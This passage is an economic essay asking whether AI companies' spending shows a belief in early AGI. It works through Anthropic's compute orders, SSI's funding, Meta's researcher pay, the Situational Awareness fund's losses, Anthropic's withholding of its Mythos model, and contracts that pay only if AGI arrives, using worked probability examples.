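In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Anthropic why a company that expects AGI soon doesn't buy more computing power. Amodei had a hunch that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, and gave it a 90% chance within ten. Patel argued that such an AI would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it should want the largest data center possible.

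Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. A data center takes one or two years to build or reserve, so the company already had to decide how much computing it wanted at the end of 2027. If tenfold growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by then, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over five years. The table shows what would happen to that order if growth fell short.

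| Growth in revenue | Revenue at the end of 2027 ($ billion a year) | Shortfall against the computing bill ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slightly slower | 800 | 200 |
| Fivefold a year | 250 | 750 |
| Tenfold a year, but one year late | 100 | 900 |

Amodei said that Anthropic would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. The $200 billion shortfall would be 20 times what the company was earning annually when it had to sign. He therefore chose to buy enough computing for revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepted that Anthropic might run short if demand grew faster.

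He was also less sure of the revenue than of the technology. He thought trillions of dollars might follow a year or two after the "country of geniuses", or possibly as many as five, though he was skeptical that it would take that long. The order pays off only if both the technology and the revenue arrive on time, so justifying it requires a much more specific belief than a belief in short timelines. The AGI believer from the earlier examples gives early AGI a 50% chance within four years. If each year is equally likely, it has a 25% chance of arriving within two years. If the revenue follows quickly enough in 60% of those cases, the order has only a 15% chance of paying off.

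Whether 15% is enough depends on how much the company wants to avoid ruin. Suppose its choice of order would leave it with the following value, in billions of dollars.

| Order | Revenue arrives on time | Revenue arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1,000 | 300 |
| Very large | 3,000 | 10 |

A company that cared only about the average outcome would choose the very large order if it saw at least a 13% chance of revenue arriving on time. A company that considers every doubling of its value equally important would need a chance of

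ln 30 / (ln 30 + ln 3) ≈ 76%,

because the very large order triples its value in one case and divides it by 30 in the other. Someone could give AGI an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the revenue a 60% chance of following, and still hold back, since together these make only 48%.

Waiting to buy computing may also be relatively cheap. Patel returned to the subject a month later in *Dylan Patel*, an interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who thought Anthropic's caution had been a serious mistake. Dylan Patel said that some AI labs were renting Nvidia's H100 chips for as much as $2.40 an hour, compared with a market price of perhaps $2 in 2024. If a company can still buy computing later at a 20% premium, it may reasonably prefer that to risking bankruptcy. But a company that expects AGI to make chips much scarcer would expect a higher premium and have more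 reason to buy early.

Nobody could have filled the largest orders. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so $1 trillion a year would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts. He expected the whole industry to add only 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027. A company's failure to buy more computing than the industry could supply is therefore no evidence of what it believes.

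Anthropic's growth in 2026 was as unpredictable as Amodei had feared. The company planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at a pace that would have multiplied them by 80 in a year, according to *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It ran short of computing capacity and rented an entire data center from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX. Growth then slowed, with revenue rising 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Over a full year, those rates would multiply revenue by about 35 and 4.7.

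Within nine months, growth went from far above the tenfold pace to slightly below the fivefold pace that Amodei had said would be ruinous. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach about $470 billion a year at the end of 2027, less than half the cost of $1 trillion of computing. Anthropic would have served more customers in the spring if it had ordered more computing, but a $1 trillion order still looks like a mistake.

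### The skeptical reading

Patel objected that caution seemed rational for someone with "more moderate timelines", and that Amodei's view of the world was compatible with AI being ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed and said he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions in revenue before 2030. In the later interview, Patel called Amodei's statements inconsistent. He said it makes no sense to be less aggressive than OpenAI if the "country of geniuses" is at most five years away and will earn trillions.

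This objection is stronger than the table of shortfalls suggests. A five-year order starting at the end of 2027 would run until the end of 2032. If Amodei is nearly sure of trillions in revenue before 2030, a delay of a year or two would leave Anthropic short of cash only temporarily, and most of the computing would still be useful. A lender who shared his confidence would cover the gap. So his fear of bankruptcy makes sense only if he doubts the revenue more than he says, or if lenders doubt it and won't help.

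*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, concludes that Anthropic is some combination of not confident enough to take the risk and unable to take it. Sellers might not have the computing, Anthropic's credit might not be good enough, or its investors might refuse. The commentary also points out that buying too early ruins a company only if it can't resell the computing at a similar price. Anthropic could hardly count on getting a similar price, because many other companies might be selling at the same time. If AGI came a year late and Anthropic resold $900 billion of unneeded computing at 80 cents on the dollar, it would lose $180 billion.

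Patel saw another apparent sign of doubt in Anthropic's plan to become profitable in 2028, about when Amodei expected the "country of geniuses", because a believer might be expected to reinvest everything at that point. Amodei replied that profits depend mostly on how well a company predicts demand. In his simplified example, a company buys $100 billion of computing. If customers pay $150 billion, the company uses half the computing to serve them and half for research, and makes a $50 billion profit. If customers pay only $90 billion, serving them takes $30 billion of the computing, research gets the other $70 billion, and the company loses $10 billion.

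One objection in the commentary is that a company could choose how much of its computing goes to research. It could buy $200 billion of computing, use three-quarters for research and ask investors to cover the $50 billion loss. Amodei thought the extra research would bring too little, because progress depends on multiplying computing rather than adding to it. Raising the research share from 50% to 70%, for example, multiplies research computing by only 1.4. Patel answered that even with diminishing returns, one more genius could be worth a lot. They disagree about how useful more computing would be, so someone who believes in early AGI could take either side.

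Relative to its size, Anthropic's spending was also less cautious than Meta's. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) contrasts Anthropic's $50 billion plan for US infrastructure with the $135 billion that Meta might spend in 2026 alone. Even spread over five years, Anthropic's plan would cost as much each year as the company's entire annual revenue at the time. Meta's $135 billion is about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue.

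How far Anthropic's restraint should lower an observer's estimate depends on which decision the observer considers. Suppose 2% of believers and 0.5% of non-believers in Anthropic's position would have signed for $1 trillion a year. Not signing then lowers the estimate only from 30% to 29.7%. Spending less aggressively than OpenAI is a fairer test. If 60% of believers and 80% of non-believers would have been that cautious, the estimate falls to 24%. The skeptics are therefore right that Amodei's caution counts against his having very short timelines, but it does so only weakly. Anthropic has since committed to about $900 billion of spending, so its caution in February no longer describes the company.

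### How much spending AGI would justify

Amodei was working out what one company could safely buy. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, have estimated how much the whole world should spend if AI can eventually automate all work. Their model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), has three parts. Spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing, more computing lets AI perform more tasks, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much the world invests to give a typical household the best lifetime consumption.

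According to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, the justified investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level in early 2025. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the standard settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

The reason is that full automation could be extremely valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation added that much to yearly output, having it one year sooner would be worth $50 trillion, and the world could sensibly pay $25 trillion for the extra year.

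The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out the assumptions behind these figures. Some of them raise the justified spending and others lower it.

| Assumption | Effect on justified spending |
|---|---|
| AI can do every task, given enough computing | Raises it |
| AI can replace workers without robots or other equipment | Raises it |
| The planner knows how much computing automation will take | Raises it |
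| The planner counts the benefits to everyone | Raises it |
| Technology outside AI doesn't improve | Lowers it |
| Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs extra | Lowers it |

Potlogea and Ho tested two of these assumptions. They first had the planner treat research on chips and software as only a tenth as productive, since companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, and investment in 2025 barely changed. When they also added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

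Actual spending is far lower. In the March interview, Dylan Patel put it at around $1 trillion for 2026, including spending by the hyperscalers' suppliers. One could conclude that investors think full automation is much less than 50% likely, because GATE's planner would spend 16 times as much even at 50%.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the planner, unlike a company, controls the whole world's savings, has no rivals, can't go bankrupt and receives every benefit of automation. The adjustment for research doesn't remove this last advantage, because the planner still counts the full value of the computing. If AI companies kept only 2.2% of the benefits, the share Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, getting full automation a year sooner would be worth $1.1 trillion to them instead of $50 trillion. This is a rough comparison, but $1.1 trillion is close to what the industry spends.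 Even if companies were certain that AGI was coming, the share of the benefits they expect to keep could therefore explain most of the gap.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other explanations, including future regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the cost of automating physical work and investors' tendency to expect life to go on as normal. They can't tell which matters most, and acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model. They see the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they would weigh this against the harm AI might do.

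The gap does show that nobody is spending as GATE's planner would. It also weakens the argument that AI budgets are so large that only AGI could explain them. A trillion dollars a year is far more than AI products earn today, but it is small next to what GATE's planner would pay for AGI. Budgets could become stronger evidence of belief in early AGI as they grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicts that after the next few years, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep expanding their computing at the current pace only if AI transformed the economy. A product optimist would find it much harder to justify spending beyond that point.

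### Five companies that watch one another

All five hyperscalers are spending heavily, but their decisions may not be five separate pieces of evidence. Suppose all five make a certain investment, and an observer had initially given a 30% chance that short timelines are the common view among the industry's leaders. Each company had a 90% chance of investing if that is the common view, and a 60% chance if it is not.

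If the companies decided independently, the observer could multiply the five likelihood ratios to get 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the estimate from 30% to 76%. If the other four copied the first, their decisions add no evidence, and the estimate is 39%, as it would be for a single company. The table shows the estimates for an observer who isn't sure whether they copied.

| Chance that the other four copied the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Estimate after all five invest |
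|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 67% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 49% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 39% |

If there is a 50% chance that the investors copied a leader, five investments provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Five non-believers would all invest only 8% of the time if they decided independently, but 60% of the time if they followed a leader. Even a small chance of copying makes it much less surprising to see five non-believers invest together.

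Companies' spending can also be linked without herding. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the biggest customers of all the large data-center builders. If several hyperscalers expand to fill orders from the same two labs, treating each expansion as separate evidence counts the same bet several times. A hyperscaler with different customers adds more evidence than another that serves the same labs.

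The same caution applies to different kinds of evidence from one company. Amodei's forecasts and Anthropic's contracts both come partly from Amodei, so an observer who has already taken his forecasts into account should give the contracts less weight.

### Whether the believers are right

Even proof that a company expects early AGI would not prove that early AGI is coming. The company's belief is evidence for early AGI only to the extent that the company would be less likely to hold it if early AGI were not coming.

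Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance of early AGI and, again, a 30% chance that a company believes in it. The table shows how the common and rare investments from the start of this section would change the observer's estimate of early AGI, for three levels of knowledge the company might have that the observer lacks.

| Company's extra knowledge | Chance that it believes if AGI will come early | Chance that it believes if AGI will come late | Estimate of early AGI after the common investment | Estimate of early AGI after the rare investment |
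|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Some | 42% | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| A lot | 66% | 21% | 23% | 38% |

In every row, the rare investment raises the estimated probability that the company believes in early AGI from 30% to 81%. But if the company has no extra knowledge, the estimated probability of early AGI itself stays at 20%. Even if the observer were certain that the best-informed company believed in early AGI, the estimated probability of early AGI would rise only to 44%.

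AI developers know things that outsiders don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform. A cloud company may know more about what customers will pay for and less about how quickly the models are improving, so its belief in early AGI is weaker evidence, even if its budget is larger. Belief is also poor evidence if it came before the knowledge. Someone who founded an AI company because they already expected AGI might have kept expecting it whatever the company's experiments showed. Amodei says that he still holds the same hypothesis about scaling as in 2017, and that he was only about 50% confident when he first saw it working in 2019. His increase in confidence since then, from 50% to 90%, is better evidence than his early belief, because it suggests that results could change his mind.

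A person's past forecasts help show how much weight to give their confidence. Amodei's have been too optimistic in some cases and too cautious in others. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but the commentary on the interview calls the prediction clearly wrong, mainly because he overestimated how quickly people would adopt the tools. In 2023 he predicted that within a few years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel considers that basically accurate, but notes that such systems still can't automate large parts of office work. Anthropic's revenue forecasts have been too low, and the commentary suggests that AI companies set these low on purpose so that they can beat them.

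This record supports taking Amodei's views on AI capabilities more seriously than his views on how fast the economy will adopt AI. But a handful of forecasts is weak evidence. Suppose a good forecaster is right 80% of the time and a poor one 40%. The good forecaster has a 38% chance of getting exactly two out of three forecasts right, and the poor one has a 29% chance. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so an observer would need many more results to tell them apart.

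## Investments that only a believer in early AGI would make

An observer learns most from an investment that few non-believers would make. To separate AGI believers from product optimists, an investment has to meet five conditions:

1. It is worth little if AGI comes late.
2. The company can't easily get out of it.
3. The people who decide on it bear the loss.
4. It brings few side benefits.
5. It costs little enough that a believer would still make it.

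A product optimist, who gives early AGI a 5% chance, refuses the investment only if the loss when AGI comes late is more than one-nineteenth of the gain when it comes early. An AGI believer, who gives it a 50% chance, accepts only if the loss is no larger than the gain. In the base example, the gain is $200 million, so the loss has to be between about $10.5 million and $200 million for only the believer to invest. The loss in that example is $80 million, which is within this range.

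That range is wide, but an investment can still fall outside it by narrowly missing several conditions at once. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the lenders charge nothing for their risk.

| Change to the base example | Loss if AGI comes late | Gain if AGI comes early | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Equipment is worth 40 instead of 20 if AGI comes late | 60 | 200 | 23% |
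| Stopping early saves a quarter of the loss | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Lenders bear a third of the loss | 53 | 200 | 21% |
| Side benefits of 20 | 60 | 220 | 21% |
| All four changes | 10 | 220 | 4.3% |

No single change brings p\* near the product optimist's 5%. With all four changes, the loss shrinks from 60 to 45, then to 30, then to 10, and the product optimist invests.

### Safe Superintelligence

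Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They meant to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. In July 2026 the company had no revenue and no plan to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). LinkedIn listed 33 employees.

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025. The data firm PitchBook put SSI's total funding at $7 billion before Nvidia agreed to invest in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount of Nvidia's investment, but several news outlets reported $5 billion. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) puts SSI's valuation at about $32 billion.

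An investor doesn't need short timelines to buy shares at that price. Suppose $320 million buys 1% of SSI, later fundraising halves the stake, and SSI would be worth $2 trillion if it built superintelligence first. The stake would be worth $10 billion in that case, so ignoring the time value of money, the investor breaks even if SSI has a 3.2% chance of success. Someone could reach 3.2% by giving superintelligence a 20% chance within ten years and SSI a 16% chance of being the company that builds it. That person might think AGI within four years is only 5% likely. Someone who was certain of early AGI but gave SSI a 2% chance of building superintelligence first would not buy the shares.

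The shares may also be worth something if SSI fails. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and hired Gross after Sutskever refused. If a sale of SSI for its staff and research returned 40% of an investor's money, the break-even chance of success would fall to 1.9%. Investors who bought in 2024 have seen the company's valuation rise sixfold without a product, so they could hope to profit just by selling to someone more optimistic.

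Sutskever's refusal to sell is better evidence of conviction than the investors' money, because he gave up a guaranteed fortune. But he seems confident in his research rather than in a particular date for AGI. According to 余, he thinks the current approach to language models is yielding diminishing returns and wants to find a different one. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that an AI able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, which is outside the four-year window. SSI can afford to wait, since $12 billion would last eight years if it spent $1.5 billion a year.

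SSI may also release a product that ordinary customers would pay for. In the same interview, Sutskever said SSI might change its plan if timelines turned out to be long, or if he decided it was valuable for the world to see powerful AI in use. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a launch could be near. According to Globes' Hebrew edition, the product is meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time.

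Nvidia has further reasons to invest. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expects to increase its computing tenfold within 12 months. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's. If SSI spent $4 billion of Nvidia's $5 billion on Nvidia equipment, and half of that was profit, Nvidia would get $2 billion back whatever happened to its shares in SSI. Nvidia did examine SSI's secret research before investing, so it knew more than most investors. But it may have seen a promising method without any indication of when that method would lead to AGI.

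### Meta's pay offers

In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Wired* reported the next month that the largest offers reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and that the first year's stock vested immediately. Meta said people were misrepresenting the size and structure of the packages. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million, of which up to $100 million could come in the first year.

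Meta can justify even these salaries on ordinary business grounds. Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year, and a researcher whose work raised Meta's advertising revenue by 0.03% would bring in more than that. Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason in an interview with *The Information*, saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the best 50 or 70 researchers. Sixty people on Deitke's terms would cost $3.75 billion a year, or 2.7% of the roughly $140 billion that Meta plans to invest in 2026. A product optimist would also hire them if they made that investment 3% more productive.

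Meta could also limit its loss. Vesting usually stops when an employee leaves, so if Meta gave up on AGI after a year and let Deitke go, it might pay him $100 million rather than $250 million. It would also have kept him from working for its rivals that year, which is valuable to any company competing to build better AI products.

Meta's large first-year payments fit short timelines, because a company that expects AI to do its own research by 2029 needs human researchers most in 2026 and 2027. But Meta would have to offer them whatever its timelines, since a recruit who leaves another AI company may have to give up a large amount of unvested stock, which the new employer has to make up for quickly. An offer that paid heavily for four years of work and nothing for research useful only after that would be stronger evidence of belief in early AGI, but few researchers would want their pay to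 depend on that distinction.

The researchers' own choices are just as hard to interpret. Someone who refuses $125 million to stay at a start-up may expect its shares to be worth far more after AGI. But refusing can also bring more money, as it did for Deitke, who got twice as much.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 predicting superintelligence by the end of the decade. He then founded a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, named after the essay. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) puts the fund's 2026 return at 439% before it nearly collapsed in July.

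Aschenbrenner told investors that his fund had lost about 67% in July, according to 张 in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that his November 24 letter put the loss for the whole third quarter at 65% after fees and said the fund was still up 88.5% for the year. These percentages are consistent, so $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 and then fallen to about $189.

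The loss in dollars is less certain. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, put the fund's size at $24 billion, so a 67% loss would be about $16 billion. The next day Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that the fund's assets had fallen from $45 billion to about $10 billion. Varun puts the loss at about $35 billion, which is the difference between Son's two figures. Some of that drop could come from the fund selling shares to repay its lenders, which wouldn't be a loss.

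**What the fund owned.** Nearly everything the fund is known to have bought would also suit a product optimist.

| Position | How it could gain from early AGI | How it could gain from ordinary AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers, such as Sandisk and SK Hynix | AGI would need huge numbers of chips | So do chatbots and coding assistants |
| Computing suppliers, such as CoreWeave and Nebius | AI labs would pay more for capacity | Other businesses rent it too |
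| Power companies and Bitcoin miners moving into AI hosting | Electricity would be scarce | Data centers already need more of it |
| Bets against software companies, such as Adobe | AGI could replace their products | Coding assistants could also weaken them |
| Shares in Anthropic | It might build AGI | Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by October 2026 |

*Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) connects the fund's power and mining investments to a race for superintelligence. The fund gave this as its reason for buying them, but an investor with no opinion about superintelligence could have bought the same shares because data centers were short of electricity.

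*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $13.68 billion of positions in the fund's filing for the first quarter of 2026, including put options on $8.46 billion of shares in major AI chip companies. A put option gains value when a share price falls, so 62% of the reported total was a bet against chip stocks or insurance against their decline. The options would have cost much less than the shares they covered, and counting them as shares gets the direction of the bet wrong. 证券时报's *大跌67%！“AI股神”道歉，基金资产急剧缩水* (2026) lists the chipmakers Micron and AMD among the fund's largest holdings, but 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) describes Micron as one of the companies the fund was betting against when the fund collapsed.

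Faber reports that Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave had each fallen more than 35% in July. Software shares rose, so the fund lost on both its long and short positions. Son says the fund may have used leverage of up to 400%. If that means it held assets worth four times its investors' money, a 17% fall was enough to wipe out two-thirds of that money. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the hedge fund company Citadel bought about $16 billion of the fund's shares at a discount of more than 10%.

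杨 reports in *城堡证券：Situational组合敞口已削减超80%，旗舰基金7月回报创4年最佳* that AI shares recovered soon afterwards. A fund without debt could have waited for the recovery. Aschenbrenner's borrowing is therefore better evidence of where he thought share prices would be within months than of when he expected superintelligence. Someone who cared only about what the shares would be worth in 2028 would have borrowed less, to be sure of still owning them then.

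Aschenbrenner bore part of the loss. Residual Research, an investment blog, says he reportedly put nearly all of his own wealth into the fund. That makes his sincerity more plausible, but he could have sincerely believed in demand for chips without believing in early AGI.

His November letter is even bolder. According to 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), he expects Anthropic's Claude to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with full superintelligence in 2028. He admits that he assumed the curve behind the automation forecast rather than fitting it to data. The fund isn't accepting new money, so he had less reason than usual to impress people, although he still had to persuade existing investors to stay.

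The letter also predicts that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 could lose most of their value. Betting against these companies would distinguish Aschenbrenner from product optimists, who expect many of them to profit from using AI. But after July the fund suspended short selling, the usual way to make such a bet. Its main positions are now Anthropic, memory chips and computing, and ordinary demand supports all three. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would accept volatility but "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". This is sensible for a fund, but it means he no longer risks everything on the forecast.

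### Withholding a finished model

A company can also show its beliefs by giving up sales. In June 2026 Dario Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cyber risks, and that this had hurt the company commercially. Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and thousands more inside private companies.

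A company that keeps a model private gives up revenue, but this doesn't by itself show that it believes in early AGI. A believer might accept the loss because a model that can speed up research is worth more to a company that expects the research to lead to AGI soon, and keeping it private stops rivals from using or copying it. But the same decision makes sense for a company that expects AGI in 2050 and is worried about hackers.

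Suppose selling the model for a few months would bring in $2 billion of profit, but releasing it carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would cost the company $300 billion through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The expected cost of the attack is $3 billion, so the company gains $1 billion on average by waiting. In the break-even formula, avoiding that $3 billion is a side benefit larger than the $2 billion cost of waiting, so p\* is zero.

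The details Amodei gave fit this explanation. Someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know how many vulnerabilities the model can find, rather than how much it speeds up research, which would matter more to someone worried about losing a race to AGI. Amodei also said in the interview that Anthropic had stopped offering its models in China, which cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of its revenue. The company is evidently willing to lose money over security, so it didn't need to forecast AGI to do so with Mythos.

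Withholding is also easy to reverse. A company can release the model once software makers have fixed the vulnerabilities, and it loses only the profit it would have made in the meantime. It may even gain, because governments and cautious business customers might trust it more. A company that is short of computing power, as Anthropic was in the spring of 2026, may be unable to serve a large new model to everyone anyway.

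An observer could learn more from what a company does after the danger has passed. If it fixed the security problem, had enough computing power to serve customers, and still used the model only for its own research, fear of misuse would no longer explain the decision. Commercial secrecy might, but the company would still be giving up sales for research with no certain return, a choice close to the base example.

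### A contract that pays only if AGI arrives

The surest way to remove the value an investment would have if AGI comes late is to write a contract that pays nothing in that case. Suppose a company pays $20 million now, and the seller pays it $100 million at the end of 2030 if AGI has arrived by then. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 million in four years is worth about $68 million today. The company should buy if

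p × 68 ≥ 20,

which means that p must be at least 29%. The AGI believer would sign, and the product optimist would not.

**Defining AGI.** An investment that pays off only if AGI arrives needs a definition of AGI, and a poor definition can stop the investment from showing belief in AGI. According to *The Information*, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant can easily check profits, but a company might earn that much from coding assistants and advertising without having AI that can do most economically valuable work. If AGI were defined by a test score instead, an AI could pass the test and still be unable to do a job.

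In the table, the contract has an assumed 90% chance of paying if AGI arrives in time, and a varying chance of paying by mistake if AGI does not.

| Chance that the contract pays although AGI hasn't arrived | Lowest probability of early AGI at which the contract is worth buying |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 0% |

At 30%, even a company that was sure AGI would come late would buy the contract, betting that ordinary AI would meet its loose definition of AGI. The contract can separate product optimists from believers in early AGI only if the optimists think ordinary AI would rarely meet the definition.

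An expert panel could apply the broader definition of AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI took this approach in October 2025, when they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any OpenAI announcement of AGI. The panel for a dated contract would need members with no stake in the result, a fixed list of jobs on which to test systems, and a deadline for its decision. It would also have to test systems that companies keep private. Otherwise a developer could decide the contract's outcome by choosing when to release a model.

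The seller might be bankrupt or unwilling to pay after AGI, so the buyer and seller would want a third party to hold the $100 million from the start. A seller who doubts that AGI will come early would add $80 million to the buyer's $20 million and receive the full $100 million, with interest, if AGI comes late. The buyer's $20 million would give the seller a 25% return over four years, or almost 6% a year, on top of the interest. That might attract someone who thinks early AGI very unlikely.

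The value of p\* depends on what the money would buy after AGI, which nobody can guarantee. With a perfect 90% contract like the one in the table's top row, p\* would be 65% if a dollar were worth half as much to the company after AGI, and the believer would refuse. If a dollar were worth 3.2 times as much, as in Chen's example of an investor who fears losing out to AI, p\* would be about 10%.

Reversing the payments avoids the problem. The economist Bryan Caplan did this in 2017 in a bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether the world would end by 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there. A company could likewise take $100 million now and promise to repay $220 million after four years unless AGI has arrived. The repayment is worth about $150 million today, so the company comes out ahead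 on average if

(1 − p) × 150 ≤ 100,

or p is at least one-third. It gets its money before AGI, when it knows what a dollar is worth. Unfortunately, a company that urgently needs cash might also take the deal, because it amounts to a loan at about 22% a year. The contract would be informative only if the company could borrow elsewhere for much less.

Even a well-written contract can attract buyers who don't expect early AGI. A software company that AGI would destroy might buy one as insurance, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A company seeking publicity might buy a small one to look confident. A buyer who can resell the contract may only be betting that its price will rise. An observer should therefore prefer a contract that the buyer can't sell, for an amount that matters to the buyer, and should check what else the buyer would gain or lose from AGI.

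### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Worth little if AGI comes late? | Hard to get out of? | Decider bears the loss? | Few side benefits? | Would a believer accept the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying SSI shares | Mostly, unless SSI is sold or launches a product | Partly, since investors may find a buyer | Partly, since funds invest other people's money | Yes for most investors, but not Nvidia | Only one who thinks SSI can win |
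| Meta's pay offers | No, researchers improve ordinary products | Partly, since later stock vests only if they stay | Partly, through Zuckerberg's 13% stake | No, they weaken rivals | Yes |
| Situational Awareness before July 2026 | No, ordinary demand supports the holdings | No, most were listed shares | Partly, with his reported personal investment | Partly, since success brings fees and fame | Yes, but with less borrowing |
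| Withholding Mythos | No, it prevents misuse either way | No, Anthropic can release it later | Yes, Anthropic loses the sales | No, it may build trust | Yes |
| Dated AGI contract | Yes, with a strict definition | Yes, if the buyer can't resell it | Yes, if the buyer uses its own money | Yes, unless it serves as insurance or publicity | Yes, at the right price |

Of these, only the dated contract can meet all five conditions, because its terms are designed to meet them. SSI is the best of the real investments, although its shares are a bet on one company as well as on AGI.

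### Whether a large separating investment can exist

Better candidates may be hard to find, because whatever becomes much more valuable with AGI, such as chips, electricity, data centers and good researchers, usually becomes more valuable with ordinary AI progress too. A company that wants to bet tens of billions of dollars on AGI has to buy these things, because nothing else is available in such quantities, but a product optimist also has a reason to buy them.

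The closer the industry gets to AGI, the harder it may be to find a large investment that only an AGI believer would make. AI that falls short of AGI but can do a third of all office work would give almost any data center a profitable use. If better ordinary products added $25 million a year to what the equipment in the base example is worth when AGI comes late, p\* would fall from 29% to 22% after one year, 13% after two, and 2.4% after three, when even the product optimist would buy.

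One answer is to combine investments so that the gains from ordinary progress cancel out. Suppose a stake in an AI lab and a stake in a general cloud company each cost $100 million today, and that interest is zero. In four years, each stake could have one of three values, in millions of dollars.

| | Early AGI | Ordinary AI boom | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab shares | 300 | 120 | 30 |
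| Cloud shares | 160 | 130 | 30 |
| Gain from buying the lab and betting against the cloud company | 140 | −10 | 0 |

The product optimist gives these outcomes probabilities of 5%, 75% and 20%. It expects to gain $11 million on the lab and $11.5 million on the cloud company, so it would buy either. But it would expect to lose $0.5 million by buying the lab and betting against the cloud company. The AGI believer gives the outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and expects to gain $67 million from the same combination. The combination therefore distinguishes the believer from the optimist, even though neither investment does so alone.

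The separation is fragile, since a side benefit of $1 million would be enough to persuade the product optimist to make the same investment. The combination is also hard to hold for four years. If cloud shares rise before lab shares do, the investor has to provide more collateral and may have to sell, much as Situational Awareness did when its AI holdings fell and software shares rose. This risk grows with the size of the position, so a careful believer would keep the position small.

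A hyperscaler can't easily bet against other companies, but its budget can still contain a separating investment, like the last two of the five data centers in the earlier example. An observer would have to know how the company divided the money to find that investment.

Some of these investments may have little connection to AI. In his November letter, Aschenbrenner predicts that gold and property will lose value. A product optimist would have no obvious reason to agree, so a large bet against either could reveal an unusual belief about AGI. But gold and property prices also depend on interest rates, so an investor with no opinion about AGI might make the same bet.

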